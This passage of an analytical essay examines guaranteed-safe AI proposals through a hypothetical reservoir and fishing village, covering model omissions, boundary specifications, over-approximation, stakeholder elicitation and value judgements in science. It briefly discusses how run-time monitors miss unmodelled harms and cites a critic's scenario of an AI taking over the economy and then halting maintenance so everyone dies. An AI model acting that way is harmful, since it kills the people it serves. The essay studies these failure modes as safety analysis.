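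### What stakeholders cannot express

The effect of leaving the river out of the model can be stated mathematically. Let s be a detailed trajectory, a full history of what happens under a policy. The abstraction map φ turns s into φ(s), the part of that history that the model records. Someone who must state preferences in the model's language can score only these records, so any utility they can express has the form v(φ(s)).

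Now take two policies that lead to each possible record with the same probability. Every preference that anyone can express in the model ranks them as equal. To prove this, write P_π(φ(s) = r) for the probability that policy π produces the record r. The expected utility of π is

E_π[v(φ(s))] = Σ_r v(r) × P_π(φ(s) = r)

The policy affects the right-hand side only through the probabilities of the records. If those probabilities are the same for both policies, so are the expected utilities, whatever v is.

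The result holds however the stakeholders combine their preferences. A weighted vote or bargaining procedure that uses only these utilities gets the same inputs for both policies, so it can't distinguish between them. Credal sets don't help either if both policies have the same set of possible distributions over records, because their worst-case expected utilities are then also the same.

Every useful model leaves out almost everything, so the cost of an omission matters more than the fact that there is one. Let u(s) be how much a stakeholder really values a trajectory, and suppose that some expressible v never differs from it by more than ε:

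|u(s) − v(φ(s))| ≤ ε for every s

Write U(π) and V(π) for the expected values of u and v under policy π. Let π_u be the best available policy according to u, and π_v the best according to v. Then

U(π_v) ≥ V(π_v) − ε ≥ V(π_u) − ε ≥ U(π_u) − 2ε

The outer steps hold because u and v differ by at most ε, and the middle step holds because π_v is the best policy under v. The stakeholder therefore loses at most 2ε by choosing the policy that looks best in the model.

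For a given abstraction map, scoring each record halfway between the best and worst trajectories that share it gives the smallest possible ε. This ε is half the largest difference in value between any two trajectories that the model records as identical. Leaving out a variable causes little error if it hardly matters to anyone, or if the variables in the model nearly determine it. For example, Google DeepMind built a table-tennis robot and trained it in simulation. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the hardest part to simulate was the soft rubber hitting the ball. The engineers approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. They left out a lot of physics but kept what they needed to predict where the ball would go.

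The bound requires v to be close to u for every trajectory, including those nobody has seen, which is hard to establish from past data. In the company's records, the river may always have flowed well when the water supply was reliable, because past operators released any water they could spare. A preference for reliable supply would then seem to protect the river as well. But a planner looking for savings could keep the supply reliable while holding the spare water back. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the general problem as Goodhart's law, under which a measure that tracks harm well in normal conditions can stop doing so once a system optimises for it.

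### Two policies for the reservoir

Suppose the planner finds two policies, A and B, with the same probabilities of every level of flood damage and supply reliability. A costs £1m less a year but leaves the river dry for 60 days a year, whereas B keeps it flowing. The model includes flood damage, supply reliability and cost, but not whether the river flows.

The villagers can't express an objection to the dry river, because in the model A and B differ only in cost. The villagers pay water bills like everyone else, so if they answer honestly, they will say they prefer the cheaper policy, A, when floods and supply are the same. A therefore wins whether the village has 1% of the votes or all of them. (If the villagers didn't care about cost at all, giving them every vote would produce a tie.) A bargaining solver like the one in the Open Agency Architecture would never choose B, because in the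 model A is better for some people and worse for nobody.

Now suppose the dry river costs the village £3m a year in lost fishing. If everyone's money counts equally, B is better by £2m a year, so the company made the wrong choice. The £2m loss is within the bound of 2ε, which is £3m here because two trajectories with the same record can differ by that much, depending on whether the river flows. But nobody can work out either figure from the model, because it leaves out the £3m fishing loss.

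The bound can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose that each person's utility runs from 0 to 1, and that the river can move a villager's utility across the whole range but affects nobody else. If the villagers together have 1% of the weight, leaving the river out of the model can lower the weighted total by at most 0.01. The company could truthfully report this as a loss to society of at most one per cent, even if the villagers lose everything they care about.

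The villagers might be able to avoid this problem, because Davidad's trajectories include the system's actions as well as the states of the world. If the reservoir's model records how much water the company releases each day, A and B no longer have the same record, and the villagers can ask for a minimum release. They would have to find out elsewhere how much water keeps the river flowing in a dry August, and the verifier would certify the amount released rather than the state of the river. This is still much better than having no say, and it takes the modellers almost no extra work. If the modellers later add the river to the model, the villagers can replace the request with what they originally wanted.

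### Boundaries, violence and cancer

The reservoir's modellers may have left out the river because they forgot it. Omissions can also be deliberate, as in davidad's favourite idea for a safety specification.

The idea relies on the researcher Andrew Critch's definition of a boundary, which *«Boundaries», Part 3a* describes as an approximate, directed version of a Markov blanket. In statistics, a Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once you know the state of the blanket, learning more about the outside tells you nothing further about the inside. Critch gives examples elsewhere, reprinted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, that include a cell's membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard and a national border.

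Davidad would express most safety requirements as bans on violating boundaries like these. A knife or a virus enters the body from outside, so such bans can cover violence and pandemics. Cancer grows inside the body, and in a passage that Kolly and Segerie quote, davidad says the architecture probably could not be used to stop people dying of it, because that would conflict with preserving the boundary.

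Someone who dies of cancer has lost as much as someone who dies of an infection, and most people would want a powerful AI system to help with both. Whether it should is a moral question, but the definition of a boundary violation settles it before any stakeholder has expressed a view. Even if the world model describes tumours in detail, a specification that scores trajectories only by their boundary violations gives two futures with the same violations the same score, regardless of how many people die of cancer in each.

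Davidad accepts this because the specification only has to guard against catastrophe, which he thinks requires very little ethics. He calls defending boundaries "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic" as human values. He also sees the system as a stopgap and expects humanity will eventually need a more ambitious way for AI to learn what people value.

This is a reasonable trade if the alternative is to wait until everyone agrees on a full list of values. Doctors can carry on treating cancer in the meantime, so patients mostly lose help they might have had. The trade looks worse the longer the stopgap lasts, which could be decades. It would also be much worse if the system enforced boundaries too strictly. Davidad gives the example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. Without a formal way to represent consent, the system might stop the surgeon, and the patient could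 do nothing about it. He thinks Critch's idea of "boundary protocols" would solve this, but in the exchange he says he doesn't yet see how to fill in the mathematics.

Another difficulty is where to draw the boundaries. Davidad is optimistic that they are natural features of the world that different observers would all find. The philosopher Andy Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, argues that in living things the Markov property does not pick out a unique or stable boundary. He is writing about where the mind ends rather than about AI, but if he is right, modellers will often have to choose boundaries that the mathematics does not settle. A comment under davidad's exchange lists some of these choices, such as when a foetus gets its own boundary and how much alcohol one person can give another before it counts as a violation. The commenter thinks that protecting life might not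 require many subjective choices, but that boundaries based on property or the rights of communities would depend on local law and custom.

The fishing village would be one of the more subjective cases, because drying the river doesn't break anyone's skin. In the exchange, davidad agrees that things like clean water and clean air would need separate requirements, on a manageably short list, so the villagers would have to get their river onto that list. They could also argue for a boundary around the whole village, including the river.

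In his 2022 post, Davidad wants the specification to guarantee a minimum of good things as well as to limit bad ones. For example, everyone should have enough resources to maintain at least their previous standard of living. This guarantee would rule out a scenario that a critic raises in the comments under the compilation, in which an AI system takes over the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops all maintenance. Everybody dies, though the system has arguably crossed no boundary. The guarantee would also protect the fishermen, provided that the model records how much they catch or earn.

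### Whether over-approximation covers what is missing

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI have a general answer to worries about gaps in the model: make it over-approximate. An over-approximate model allows for everything that could happen and usually for some things that couldn't. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a safety guarantee needs a sound model but not a complete one, from which every truth would follow. For instance, a model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without giving the exact temperature.

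The essay's best example responds to a critic who argued that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would mean simulating an entire human body, molecule by molecule. The essay proposes a simpler check, which pairs every protein the virus can make with every protein on the surface of human cells and models each pair in a tiny patch of the cell's membrane. The virus can't infect anyone if no pair lets it into the cell. The test requires no knowledge of the rest of the body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells too.

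This works because the modellers already know which harm they want to prevent. Infection requires entry into a cell, so they have reason to think the rest of the body doesn't matter for this question and can leave it out. The reservoir's modellers, however, haven't thought about the river at all. The table shows what over-approximation does for the villagers' limit of ten dry days a year, depending on what the model contains.

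| What the model predicts about dry days | Does A pass the limit? | Does B pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it has no river | Nobody can state the limit | Nobody can state the limit |
| Anything from 0 to 365 under either policy | No | No |
| 40 to 80 under A, 0 to 5 under B | No | Yes |

A model can be sound without including the river. Even a model with only one state, "something happens", would satisfy Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition of a sound abstraction, because it is never wrong.

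If the modellers add the river but claim to know nothing about it, a fixed limit on dry days gives the villagers a veto. The verifier has to assume the worst, so it rejects both A and B, including the policy that would have left the river flowing. The villagers lose this veto if they state a preference for fewer dry days instead of a fixed limit, because both policies then have the same worst case, 365 dry days, and A wins on cost again.

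Rough ranges are enough for the verifier to tell the policies apart. A hydrologist might supply them in an afternoon, without a detailed model of the river. Over-approximation is most useful to stakeholders here because it makes a new variable much easier to add, which weakens the modellers' excuse for leaving it out. Someone must still think of the river before it can be added to the model.

Run-time monitoring is meant to be another safeguard. A monitor compares sensor readings with the model's predictions and switches to a backup controller if they disagree. It wouldn't detect a dry river, because the model makes no predictions about the river and the company has no gauge there.

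A commenter under Kolly and Segerie's post suggests an approach that might work better when deciding whether a model of a computer must contain every zero-day, meaning every security flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The commenter wonders whether a conservative model could instead output "maybe a zero-day" as soon as a program does anything outside a simple set of well-understood actions. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a similar safeguard for physics-based models, requiring that the system never leave the conditions in which the theories are known to be accurate.

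The water company could apply this to the reservoir by keeping its releases within the range that operators have used over the past thirty years. If those operators always kept some water flowing, the rule would exclude policy A even if nobody had mentioned the river. It would protect people the modellers had never thought of, which widening the range of an existing variable cannot do. The company would have to give up some new policies that are cheaper and harmless. The villagers would also lose out if past practice was bad for them, because the rule would accept a routine that already dries the river for 50 days a year simply because it is familiar.

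People are harder to cover in this way than rivers. Under another copy of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a commenter asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The essay accepts that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and recommends it for problems such as electricity grids and supply chains. A reservoir seems similar enough to these when the question is about water. If the villagers want to know whether their children will move away when the fishing fails, the modellers could allow for every possibility from nobody leaving to everybody leaving. A limit on how many families may leave would then rule out both policies, even though only one dries the river.

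## How stakeholders' preferences are entered

Even if the villagers win their argument and the reservoir's modellers add the river's flow to the model, the verifier won't protect the river until a stakeholder asks for that in the model's language. So someone has to admit the villagers as stakeholders, and someone or something has to turn what they say into a formula.

### Who counts as a stakeholder

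None of the proposals settles who the stakeholders would be. Kolly and Segerie also ask how to evaluate what each stakeholder gains or loses in each scenario, which would remain a question even if everyone agreed on who the stakeholders were. If a fisherman loses his catch and finds better-paid work in a warehouse, the company might record a gain even though he considers the change a loss.

Kolly and Segerie print an answer in which davidad argues that the architecture could help govern powerful AI, because rival developers would have a reason to join one coalition if its bargain left everyone better off than a race would. But he says that requiring developers to use the architecture isn't enough, and that a proposal must also include "something substantive about who gets to be high-bargaining-power stakeholders". His examples are citizens' assemblies and elected representatives.

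Bargaining power depends partly on what happens if the talks fail. Turan and colleagues favour Nash bargaining, a standard method that compares each plan with having no agreement. For two parties, it selects the plan that gives the largest value of

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are what the plan is worth to each side, and d₁ and d₂ are what each would get without a deal. Suppose the company and the village each score their own favourite plan 1 and the other's favourite 0, while a compromise is worth 0.8 to both. If the company runs the reservoir as it likes when talks fail, it already has 1 and no reason to compromise. If a coin toss decides who gets their way, each side can expect only 0.5, and both gain 0.3 by compromising. Davidad's code for the two-party case uses this second rule, called Random Dictator. It gives the village as much power as the company, provided that the village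 is on the list and the company can't ignore the result.

Villagers on the list might not take part in person. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) considers giving each citizen a personal AI agent that could vote for them. It tests how well language models predict which of two policy proposals someone prefers, using data from Brazucracia, an online platform where people rank proposals. The predictions were more accurate for people who described themselves as younger, liberal and more educated. If the fishermen are mostly older and left school early, agents like these would probably predict their preferences less accurately than those of the company's managers.

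### From a wish to a formula

The elicitors, the AI services that help people state their wishes, would work mainly through conversation. Davidad contrasts this with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's approach, in which software learns people's values from their behaviour. A commenter asked why anyone should write wishes down formally when people could judge each plan instead. Davidad replied that such judgements are inconsistent, both between people and within one person, even across scenarios that ought to be equivalent. He compares formal requirements to laws, and credits the clear limits laws set with much of the historical reduction in bad outcomes.

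A villager might begin by saying, "Don't let the river dry up." An elicitor would have to ask what counts as dry, and for how long. In Kolly and Segerie's account, the result is a function on trajectories. Let D(s) be the number of days in the year, on trajectory s, when the flow past the village falls below one cubic metre per second. The requirement might then be

P(D(s) > 10) ≤ 0.01

for every probability distribution in the model's credal set. The villager mentioned none of these three numbers. They come either from his answers to the elicitor's questions or from the elicitor's guesses, and he should be able to tell which.

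Other elicitors then try to break the formula by generating trajectories that satisfy it but that people would strongly disapprove of. One might show the river running dry for exactly ten days, all while the fish are spawning. The villagers reject this, so the elicitor adds a condition that rules out dry days in the spawning season. In another, the flow might stay just above one cubic metre per second all summer, which doesn't count as dry but leaves the boats stuck in the mud. The villagers raise the threshold, and the elicitors search again.

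Asking villagers what they object to is a good way to find out what they want, because it is much easier to object to a bad summer than to define a good one. But the search may stop before the formula is right, either because the elicitor can't predict what would upset the villagers or because the villagers are tired of answering questions. Kolly and Segerie hope that the process would weed out harmful wishes, but they are unsure how robust the whole process is.

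### When the formula is not the problem

Suppose an elicitor shows the villagers a year in which the river flows steadily, and a fisherman objects that water from the bottom of the reservoir will be too cold for the fish. The model includes how much water the company releases but not the water's temperature. Revising the formula can't fix this, so somebody has to add temperature to the model.

Davidad's post keeps the elicitors' search separate from the modellers' search for surprising trajectories. The modellers' search presumably leads to corrections in the model, and the elicitors' search to corrections in the formulas. The post describes no way for the fisherman's objection to reach the modellers.

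According to Kolly and Segerie, the agenda-setting system that decides what to model next also decides which moral requirement to formalise next. An elicitor could therefore send it the objection, with a note that no formula in the current language would satisfy the fisherman. The designers would then need to decide how soon the modellers must respond, and whether the company can use its policy in the meantime.

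An elicitor could also test for the problem directly by describing two years with identical entries in the model, one with warm water and one with cold, and asking the fisherman about each. If he accepts one and rejects the other, the model is missing something he cares about. The elicitor would need to think of temperature first, but a language model's training text may well have covered cold water and fish even if the formal model contains neither. Most of what it learned about rivers in training would be useful, including details that nobody has formalised.

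This works only if the elicitor goes beyond the model's own trajectories. If it only turns them into charts of flow, a villager who isn't thinking about temperature will probably approve a chart that looks healthy. The record will then show that he reviewed and accepted the scenario.

### Updating old preferences

When the modellers added the river, earlier participants had already entered their preferences in terms of flood damage, supply reliability and cost, so their formulas don't include the river. The rebasing step is supposed to update these formulas.

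Suppose that one householder's formula is

u = 0.5f + 0.3r + 0.2c

where f, r and c score a policy from 0 to 1 on avoiding floods, on reliability and on low cost. The easiest update is to leave the formula as it is. It still works in the new model, but it now gives the river a weight of zero. The householder never said that she was indifferent to the river, because nobody asked her.

This affects the choice between policy A, which is cheaper but dries the river, and policy B, which keeps it flowing. The model now represents this difference, but every old formula like the householder's still favours A. If 99% of the votes come from people with old formulas, the villagers will lose by as much as if the modellers had never added the river.

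When Git rebases someone's work onto a newer version, it stops if both have changed the same lines, so that the user can resolve the conflict. This would happen if the modellers had split "supply reliability" into separate variables for homes and farms and edited a line of the formula that a stakeholder had also changed. But if they added a variable for the river in a file that her formula doesn't touch, Git would report no conflict. A preference system that worked the same way would miss the cases where people have said nothing about a new variable.

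Starting again with equal weights is no more neutral. Turan and colleagues propose an interface that initially gives each of n features a weight of 1/n. With four features, the river would get a quarter of the weight before anyone had expressed a view about it.

A better update would treat the new weight as unknown. Call it k, and multiply the old weights by 1 − k so that their proportions stay the same. If one policy is best whatever k is, the system has no need to ask. To compare A with B, suppose that A scores 1 on cost and 0 on the river, and that B scores the reverse. B is then better for the householder if

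k > 0.2(1 − k)

which means that k must be more than 1/6. The elicitor can put this to her as a single question: would she give up her share of the £1m saving to stop the river running dry for 60 days? Questions like this would take little of each person's time. If she doesn't answer, the system still needs a default, but it could at least report that the result depends on her silence.

### Choosing a measure for fairness

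Turan and colleagues also propose a minimal method that needs no world model. Experts or policymakers describe the available decisions, such as ways of dividing a budget, and participants state preferences over the decisions instead of their predicted effects. The software asks each participant, "what features of the decision do you care about?" It then proposes a measure for each feature. For fairness, this might be the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone gets the same. If someone wants a particular project to receive money, the measure could be a threshold on that project's share of the budget.

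Each participant then weights the features. The interface would show a varied set of feasible decisions on a line from worst to best. For each feature the participant named, the set would include at least one decision that is best for that feature. As the participant moves a slider, the decisions would change places immediately.

This lets participants name features the designers never thought of, but the software proposes the measures. The roadmap doesn't say whether participants could reject a proposed measure, which would matter even in a very simple case.

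Suppose the water company has to choose between two plans that benefit three villages. The Gini coefficient for n villages with benefits x₁ to xₙ and an average benefit of x̄ is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Under the first plan, each village gets 3, so every difference is zero and G is zero. Under the second, they get 4, 6 and 8. The differences add up to 16 when each pair counts in both directions, and the villages get 6 on average, so G is 16/108, or about 0.15.

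| Plan | Benefits to the villages | Gini coefficient | Benefit to the worst-off village |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Second | 4, 6, 8 | 0.15 | 4 |

The first plan is fairer according to the Gini coefficient, but the second gives every village more, so it is fairer if fairness means doing as well as possible for the worst-off. Someone who names fairness as a goal and accepts the Gini coefficient as its measure could therefore end up supporting a plan that is worse for all three villages.

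Some people might want that, because large gaps between neighbouring villages can cause resentment, which the benefit figures may not include. But they should know they are choosing it. Suppose the participant also cares about the total benefit, and the software gives the better plan on each feature a score of 1 and the other a score of 0. The first plan then wins whenever the weight on fairness is more than a half. If the software had measured fairness by the benefit to the worst-off village, the second plan would win at every weight.

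The interface might help someone notice the problem, because she would see (3, 3, 3) ranked above (4, 6, 8). But if she can only move the sliders, she has to turn fairness down to get the ranking she wants. The system would then record that she doesn't care much about fairness, when she actually disagrees about how to measure it.

A bargaining solver might not detect this either, because it scores plans by the utilities people have entered. If everyone in the three villages has put most of their weight on the Gini coefficient, the solver will rate the first plan as better for all of them.

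### Elicitation with a list that others have chosen

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They argue that asking people about decisions rather than results confuses means with ends. In most earlier studies of organ allocation, participants chose which of two patients should have priority. Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked 26 people from academic communities to choose between pairs of results for the whole US heart-transplant system.

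Each result consisted of six figures, including the years of life gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list and the transplant rate for people from disadvantaged communities. Estimating a participant's weights took about 40 choices, and the weights predicted 76% of the answers to ten further questions. On average, participants gave 0.37 of the weight to years of life gained and 0.28 to survival on the waiting list. In a simulation using 2019 records, a policy optimised for the average weights scored 95% of what perfect foresight would have achieved, compared with 66% for current US policy.

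These scores come from the same six objectives, which the researchers had settled with clinical experts. A participant who cared about the strain on patients' families, for example, could not add it. Participants could explain their choices in writing, but the researchers used these comments only to test whether language models would predict the answers better than the weights did, and found that they didn't. For a future policy, someone could read the comments for objectives missing from the list.

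There is a mathematical reason to keep such a list short. Zilberstein and colleagues show that the number of comparisons has to grow at least in proportion to the number of objectives, even if each person's utility is a simple weighted sum. If utilities can take any form in which more of a good thing is never worse, the information needed to find the best result for just two people can grow exponentially. Weighted sums can be learned from much less information, but they can't directly express a limit such as the villagers' ten dry days, so someone first has to build the limit into one of the objectives.

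An AI system can also choose the list. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model suggest reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condense these reasons into ten dimensions. For moral dilemmas, the dimensions included privacy, efficiency and adherence to tradition. They ran one experiment on dilemmas with 450 people and another on films with 449. Each participant made 20 choices. Some also saw what the system had inferred from each choice on three of the dimensions, and could remove an inference or change its rating.

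Using the ten dimensions rather than ten random ones improved predictions of other choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, so the language model had found dimensions that matter. Participants' corrections usually improved predictions further. For dilemmas, removing inferences added 4.5 points and changing ratings added 2.3. For films, changing ratings added 2.6 points. Removing inferences about films added nothing measurable, but the participants who did so still clearly preferred the profiles that included their corrections.

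The result for films is a reason to be careful about using approval as a test. People may like a description of themselves because they helped to edit it, even if it predicts their choices no better. Participants also couldn't add an eleventh dimension, so the experiments don't show what they would have added.

A list of preferences can omit features that matter a great deal. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they wanted from AI assistants with how they rated actual responses. Features the survey had not asked about, such as length and formatting, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as automatic text measures of the surveyed qualities. The results also depended on how a quality was measured. People who prioritised a quality tended to favour responses from models that other people perceived as strong on it, but not responses that scored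 higher on the text measure. Written feedback was more informative about length, since people who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings.

### Letting people define the measures

*Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which participants had much more control. The system it tests, AttriFy, lets people name a quality they care about in a collection of school essays, such as originality. AttriFy prompts them to clarify what they mean, then writes a short program to measure the quality. People can see how the program scores the essays, and they can accept it, reject it or ask for changes. Each of the 32 participants spent 15 minutes with AttriFy and 15 with an ordinary chatbot that could write the same kind of program.

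Participants accepted 88% of the measures from AttriFy and 91% of those from the chatbot. When the researchers ran the programs on 200 essays, 38% gave a score of zero to more than half of them. Most of the programs looked for words on a fixed list. A zero isn't always wrong, because some qualities are rare, but an essay can be original without containing any word on a program's list for originality. Some participants also accepted programs that didn't match what they had said they wanted, but the researchers haven't yet measured how often this happened.

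Of these experiments, this one is the closest to what an elicitor would do, and it suggests that a right to reject measures is not enough. The participants saw a description of each program and a table of its scores but rarely rejected one. They had only 15 minutes and nothing at stake, so villagers worried about their river might check more carefully. But the villagers would have to judge formulas about hydrology, which most people know less about than school essays.

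More questions don't always make a wish easier to formalise. Holter and colleagues estimated how many different interpretations each description allowed, a property they call softness. Within topics, their estimate rose between one answer and the next in 85 cases and fell in 89. One participant began with strong reasoning, then added empirical evidence, credible sources and the integration of findings. She had explained herself more fully, but each addition gave the software something else to interpret. (Another complained of the system's "fundamental absence of taste".)

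### Groups that deliberate with AI

The experiments so far dealt with people one at a time, but the villagers may want to work out a common position first. The best-known test of AI help with this used the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers tried with 5,734 UK residents in 2023, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). In its virtual citizens' assembly, groups of four or five people gave their opinions on a question. The system wrote four possible group statements, the participants ranked and criticised them, and the system then wrote four revised ones (*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, 2026).

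*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators by a majority of more than 56%. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a review of the findings, reports that statements revised after criticism won more approval and gave minority views more than their proportional weight. That extra weight could help a small village, but a system that had to respect agreed voting weights would need to correct for it.

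Later studies give more mixed results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to allocate money to charities. AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having one. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) had groups choose between candidates, one of whom was the correct choice. A facilitator for the whole group was best at bringing out information about that candidate. In half of the groups with this kind of facilitator, at least two members had access to all of the candidate's exceptional qualities. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* cites a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it.

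None of these experiments required anyone to build a formal model, so they are only indirect evidence about elicitors. Their most useful feature for the villagers is the round of criticism, in which people can object in their own words and get a new draft. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* takes a stricter standard from critics of the Habermas Machine, who want participants to be able to trace, contest and reshape how the system represents their contributions. The machine's protocol partly meets this standard, because participants can change the group's statement. It has no step for changing the question, which the researchers picked from a list of about 5,500 using participants' earlier ratings of which topics were important.

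## Whether a world model can be free of value judgements

The water company could answer the villagers by offering to separate facts from values. Hydrologists would predict what each release policy does to the river, and everyone affected would then say how much they mind. This would spare the villagers from checking equations and the hydrologists from deciding whose fishing matters.

Davidad favours a division of this kind. He wants the AI modellers to produce "purely descriptive" models, and for very simple worlds he would have forecasters predict the outcomes and stakeholders value them. Let P(o | a) be the forecasters' probability that action a leads to outcome o, and let uᵢ(o) be how much stakeholder i values that outcome. The expected value of the action to that stakeholder is then

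Uᵢ(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × uᵢ(o)

The forecasters supply P and each stakeholder supplies a u. Both groups must work from the same list of outcomes, and davidad doesn't say who would draw it up.

### What the division offers

The most obvious merit of the division is that it uses expertise, since people who have spent years measuring rivers will usually predict them better than voters would. It also guards against forecasts biased by what people want. Policy A saves the company £1m a year and dries the river for 60 days, so a forecast of 5 dry days would suit the company, while villagers hoping for compensation might prefer a forecast of 100. If both sides have to accept the hydrologists' figure, they must argue openly about what a dry day is worth. They can also bargain over compensation without first agreeing on how rivers work.

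*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) adds a political argument. Governments act on scientific findings, so if those findings depend on scientists' moral views, a few experts end up setting goals that democratic institutions should set. On this view, the division protects the villagers from the hydrologists' values as well as the company's.

The value-free ideal is the principle that moral and political values should play no part in justifying scientific findings. As Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, philosophers who wanted to keep science above the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s distinguished how scientists discover an idea from how they justify it, and held that justification should rest only on reason and evidence.

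### Rudner and the risk of being wrong

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values enter justification too. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists who accept or reject one must decide whether the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

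A reviewer who approves an edit to a world model is accepting a hypothesis in this sense. Suppose the edit states that the village's river keeps flowing as long as the company releases two cubic metres of water per second, and that this has held in all six dry summers on record. Six summers may be enough evidence if a mistake would strand a few boats for an afternoon, but the hydrologist may want to wait for more data if a mistake would kill a year's young fish. She can't work out from the flow records which standard to use.

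Philosophers now call this problem inductive risk. Heather Douglas revived it in 2000 with a study of dioxins, which Betz summarises. If scientists wrongly conclude that dioxins are highly carcinogenic, regulators will shut down useful industries. If scientists wrongly clear them, the public will remain exposed to a poison. Douglas found that scientists made choices affecting the balance between these errors well before the final verdict. They had to set a level of statistical significance, interpret ambiguous data, and choose between a model with a safe threshold and one in which even the smallest dose carries some risk.

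### Jeffrey's reply and probabilistic models

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A physician wants to give it to a child and a veterinarian wants to give it to a monkey, and no single verdict on the batch can suit both.

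Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that using a good batch does 1 unit of good and using a contaminated one does L units of harm. If p is the probability of contamination, using the batch is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × 1 > p × L, or p < 1/(1 + L)

If L is 9,999 for the child and 99 for the monkey, the physician should accept a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 and the veterinarian a risk of up to 1 in 100. A scientist who reports that p is 1 in 1,000 gives both of them the information they need. If she instead declares the batch safe, she misleads the physician, and if she declares it unsafe, she misleads the veterinarian.

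A world model that returns probabilities fits Jeffrey's plan. The model supplies the chance of harm, and the specification sets the acceptable limit, such as one in ten thousand in Dalrymple's sample. Jeffrey's argument is stronger for a world model than for a single study, because many people will use the same model for different purposes. An equation that is accurate enough for the company's flood planning may be too rough for protecting spawning grounds.

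Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, though he considered the objection one of the most serious to his view. He also admitted that his account looks very different from ordinary science. Textbooks on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws, without assigning them probabilities. Much of a world model is also stated without probabilities. The verifier may handle the model's probabilities carefully, but it takes the equations behind them as given, so somebody must have decided that those equations were good enough.

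### Betz's reply and credal sets

Betz thinks both sides paid too much attention to probabilities. When scientists can't justify a probability, they can claim only that an outcome is possible, lies within a certain range, or follows from certain assumptions. They can keep weakening the claim until it is as well established as the fact that coal burns. In the extreme case, they can admit that they don't know.

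His model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors. Authors who know very little about a quantity should say so. As they learn more, they can report whether it will rise or fall, then its order of magnitude, then a range, then a probability, and finally a probability distribution or a set of distributions.

That last option is a credal set, so using credal sets in a world model follows Betz's advice. In *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, Parker describes a simpler case from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each emissions scenario, the IPCC took the average warming that the models projected and gave a range from 40% below it to 60% above it. An average of 3°C would give a range of 1.8°C to 4.8°C. The IPCC called this range "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%. Several studies had assigned 90% probability to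 narrower ranges, but the IPCC's experts took the studies' limitations into account.

Douglas, whom Betz quotes, answers that a scientist who hedges by reporting an uncertainty must still judge whether the report is accurate enough, and that this judgement depends on what would happen if the report were wrong. The water company's hydrologist could face this problem with a new policy, C. By the usual standards of her field, she expects 0 to 8 dry days a year. If she allows for a kind of drought that the records are too short to include, the range becomes 0 to 12. The villagers' limit is ten days, so C passes with the narrower range and fails with the wider one. The villagers lose fish if she wrongly chooses the narrower range, and the company loses a good policy if she widens it needlessly.

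Betz would have her report both ranges and the assumption behind each, which works well for one quantity. But a model with twenty such choices has over a million versions, and a useful world model would have far more choices. Betz grants that scientists may lack the resources to work through every combination, but he regards this as a practical obstacle to an ideal that is still worth pursuing. That seems a fair defence of the ideal, but the company has to give the verifier a particular version of the model, so someone has to choose the widths.

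Other critics doubt that advisers can always report their uncertainty as they hold it. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that even the IPCC has to "translate" claims, and Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers must make value judgements for deep-seated practical reasons. In the IPCC's vocabulary, for example, "unlikely" covers probabilities from 0% to 33%, and "about as likely as not" covers 33% to 66%. If an author's evidence supports a range of 25% to 45%, neither term fits, and the author may reasonably ask which misunderstanding would be worse. Modelling languages can force similar choices, as when software divides a continuous curve into bands.

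### Who decides how cautious to be

Reporting uncertainty as a credal set fits Betz's view, but the usual way of using the set does not. Betz wants democratically legitimate decision makers to choose how much risk to run after scientists have laid out the possibilities. Requiring a bound to hold for every distribution in the set builds that choice into the verifier before the decision makers can make it.

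Jeffrey criticised a close relative of this rule, minimax, in which people minimise the greatest risk they might face. He thought it presupposed that nature was oddly sensitive to human likes and dislikes, like a hostile player in a game. He accepted that maximum caution is sometimes right, but said we lack an account of when it is.

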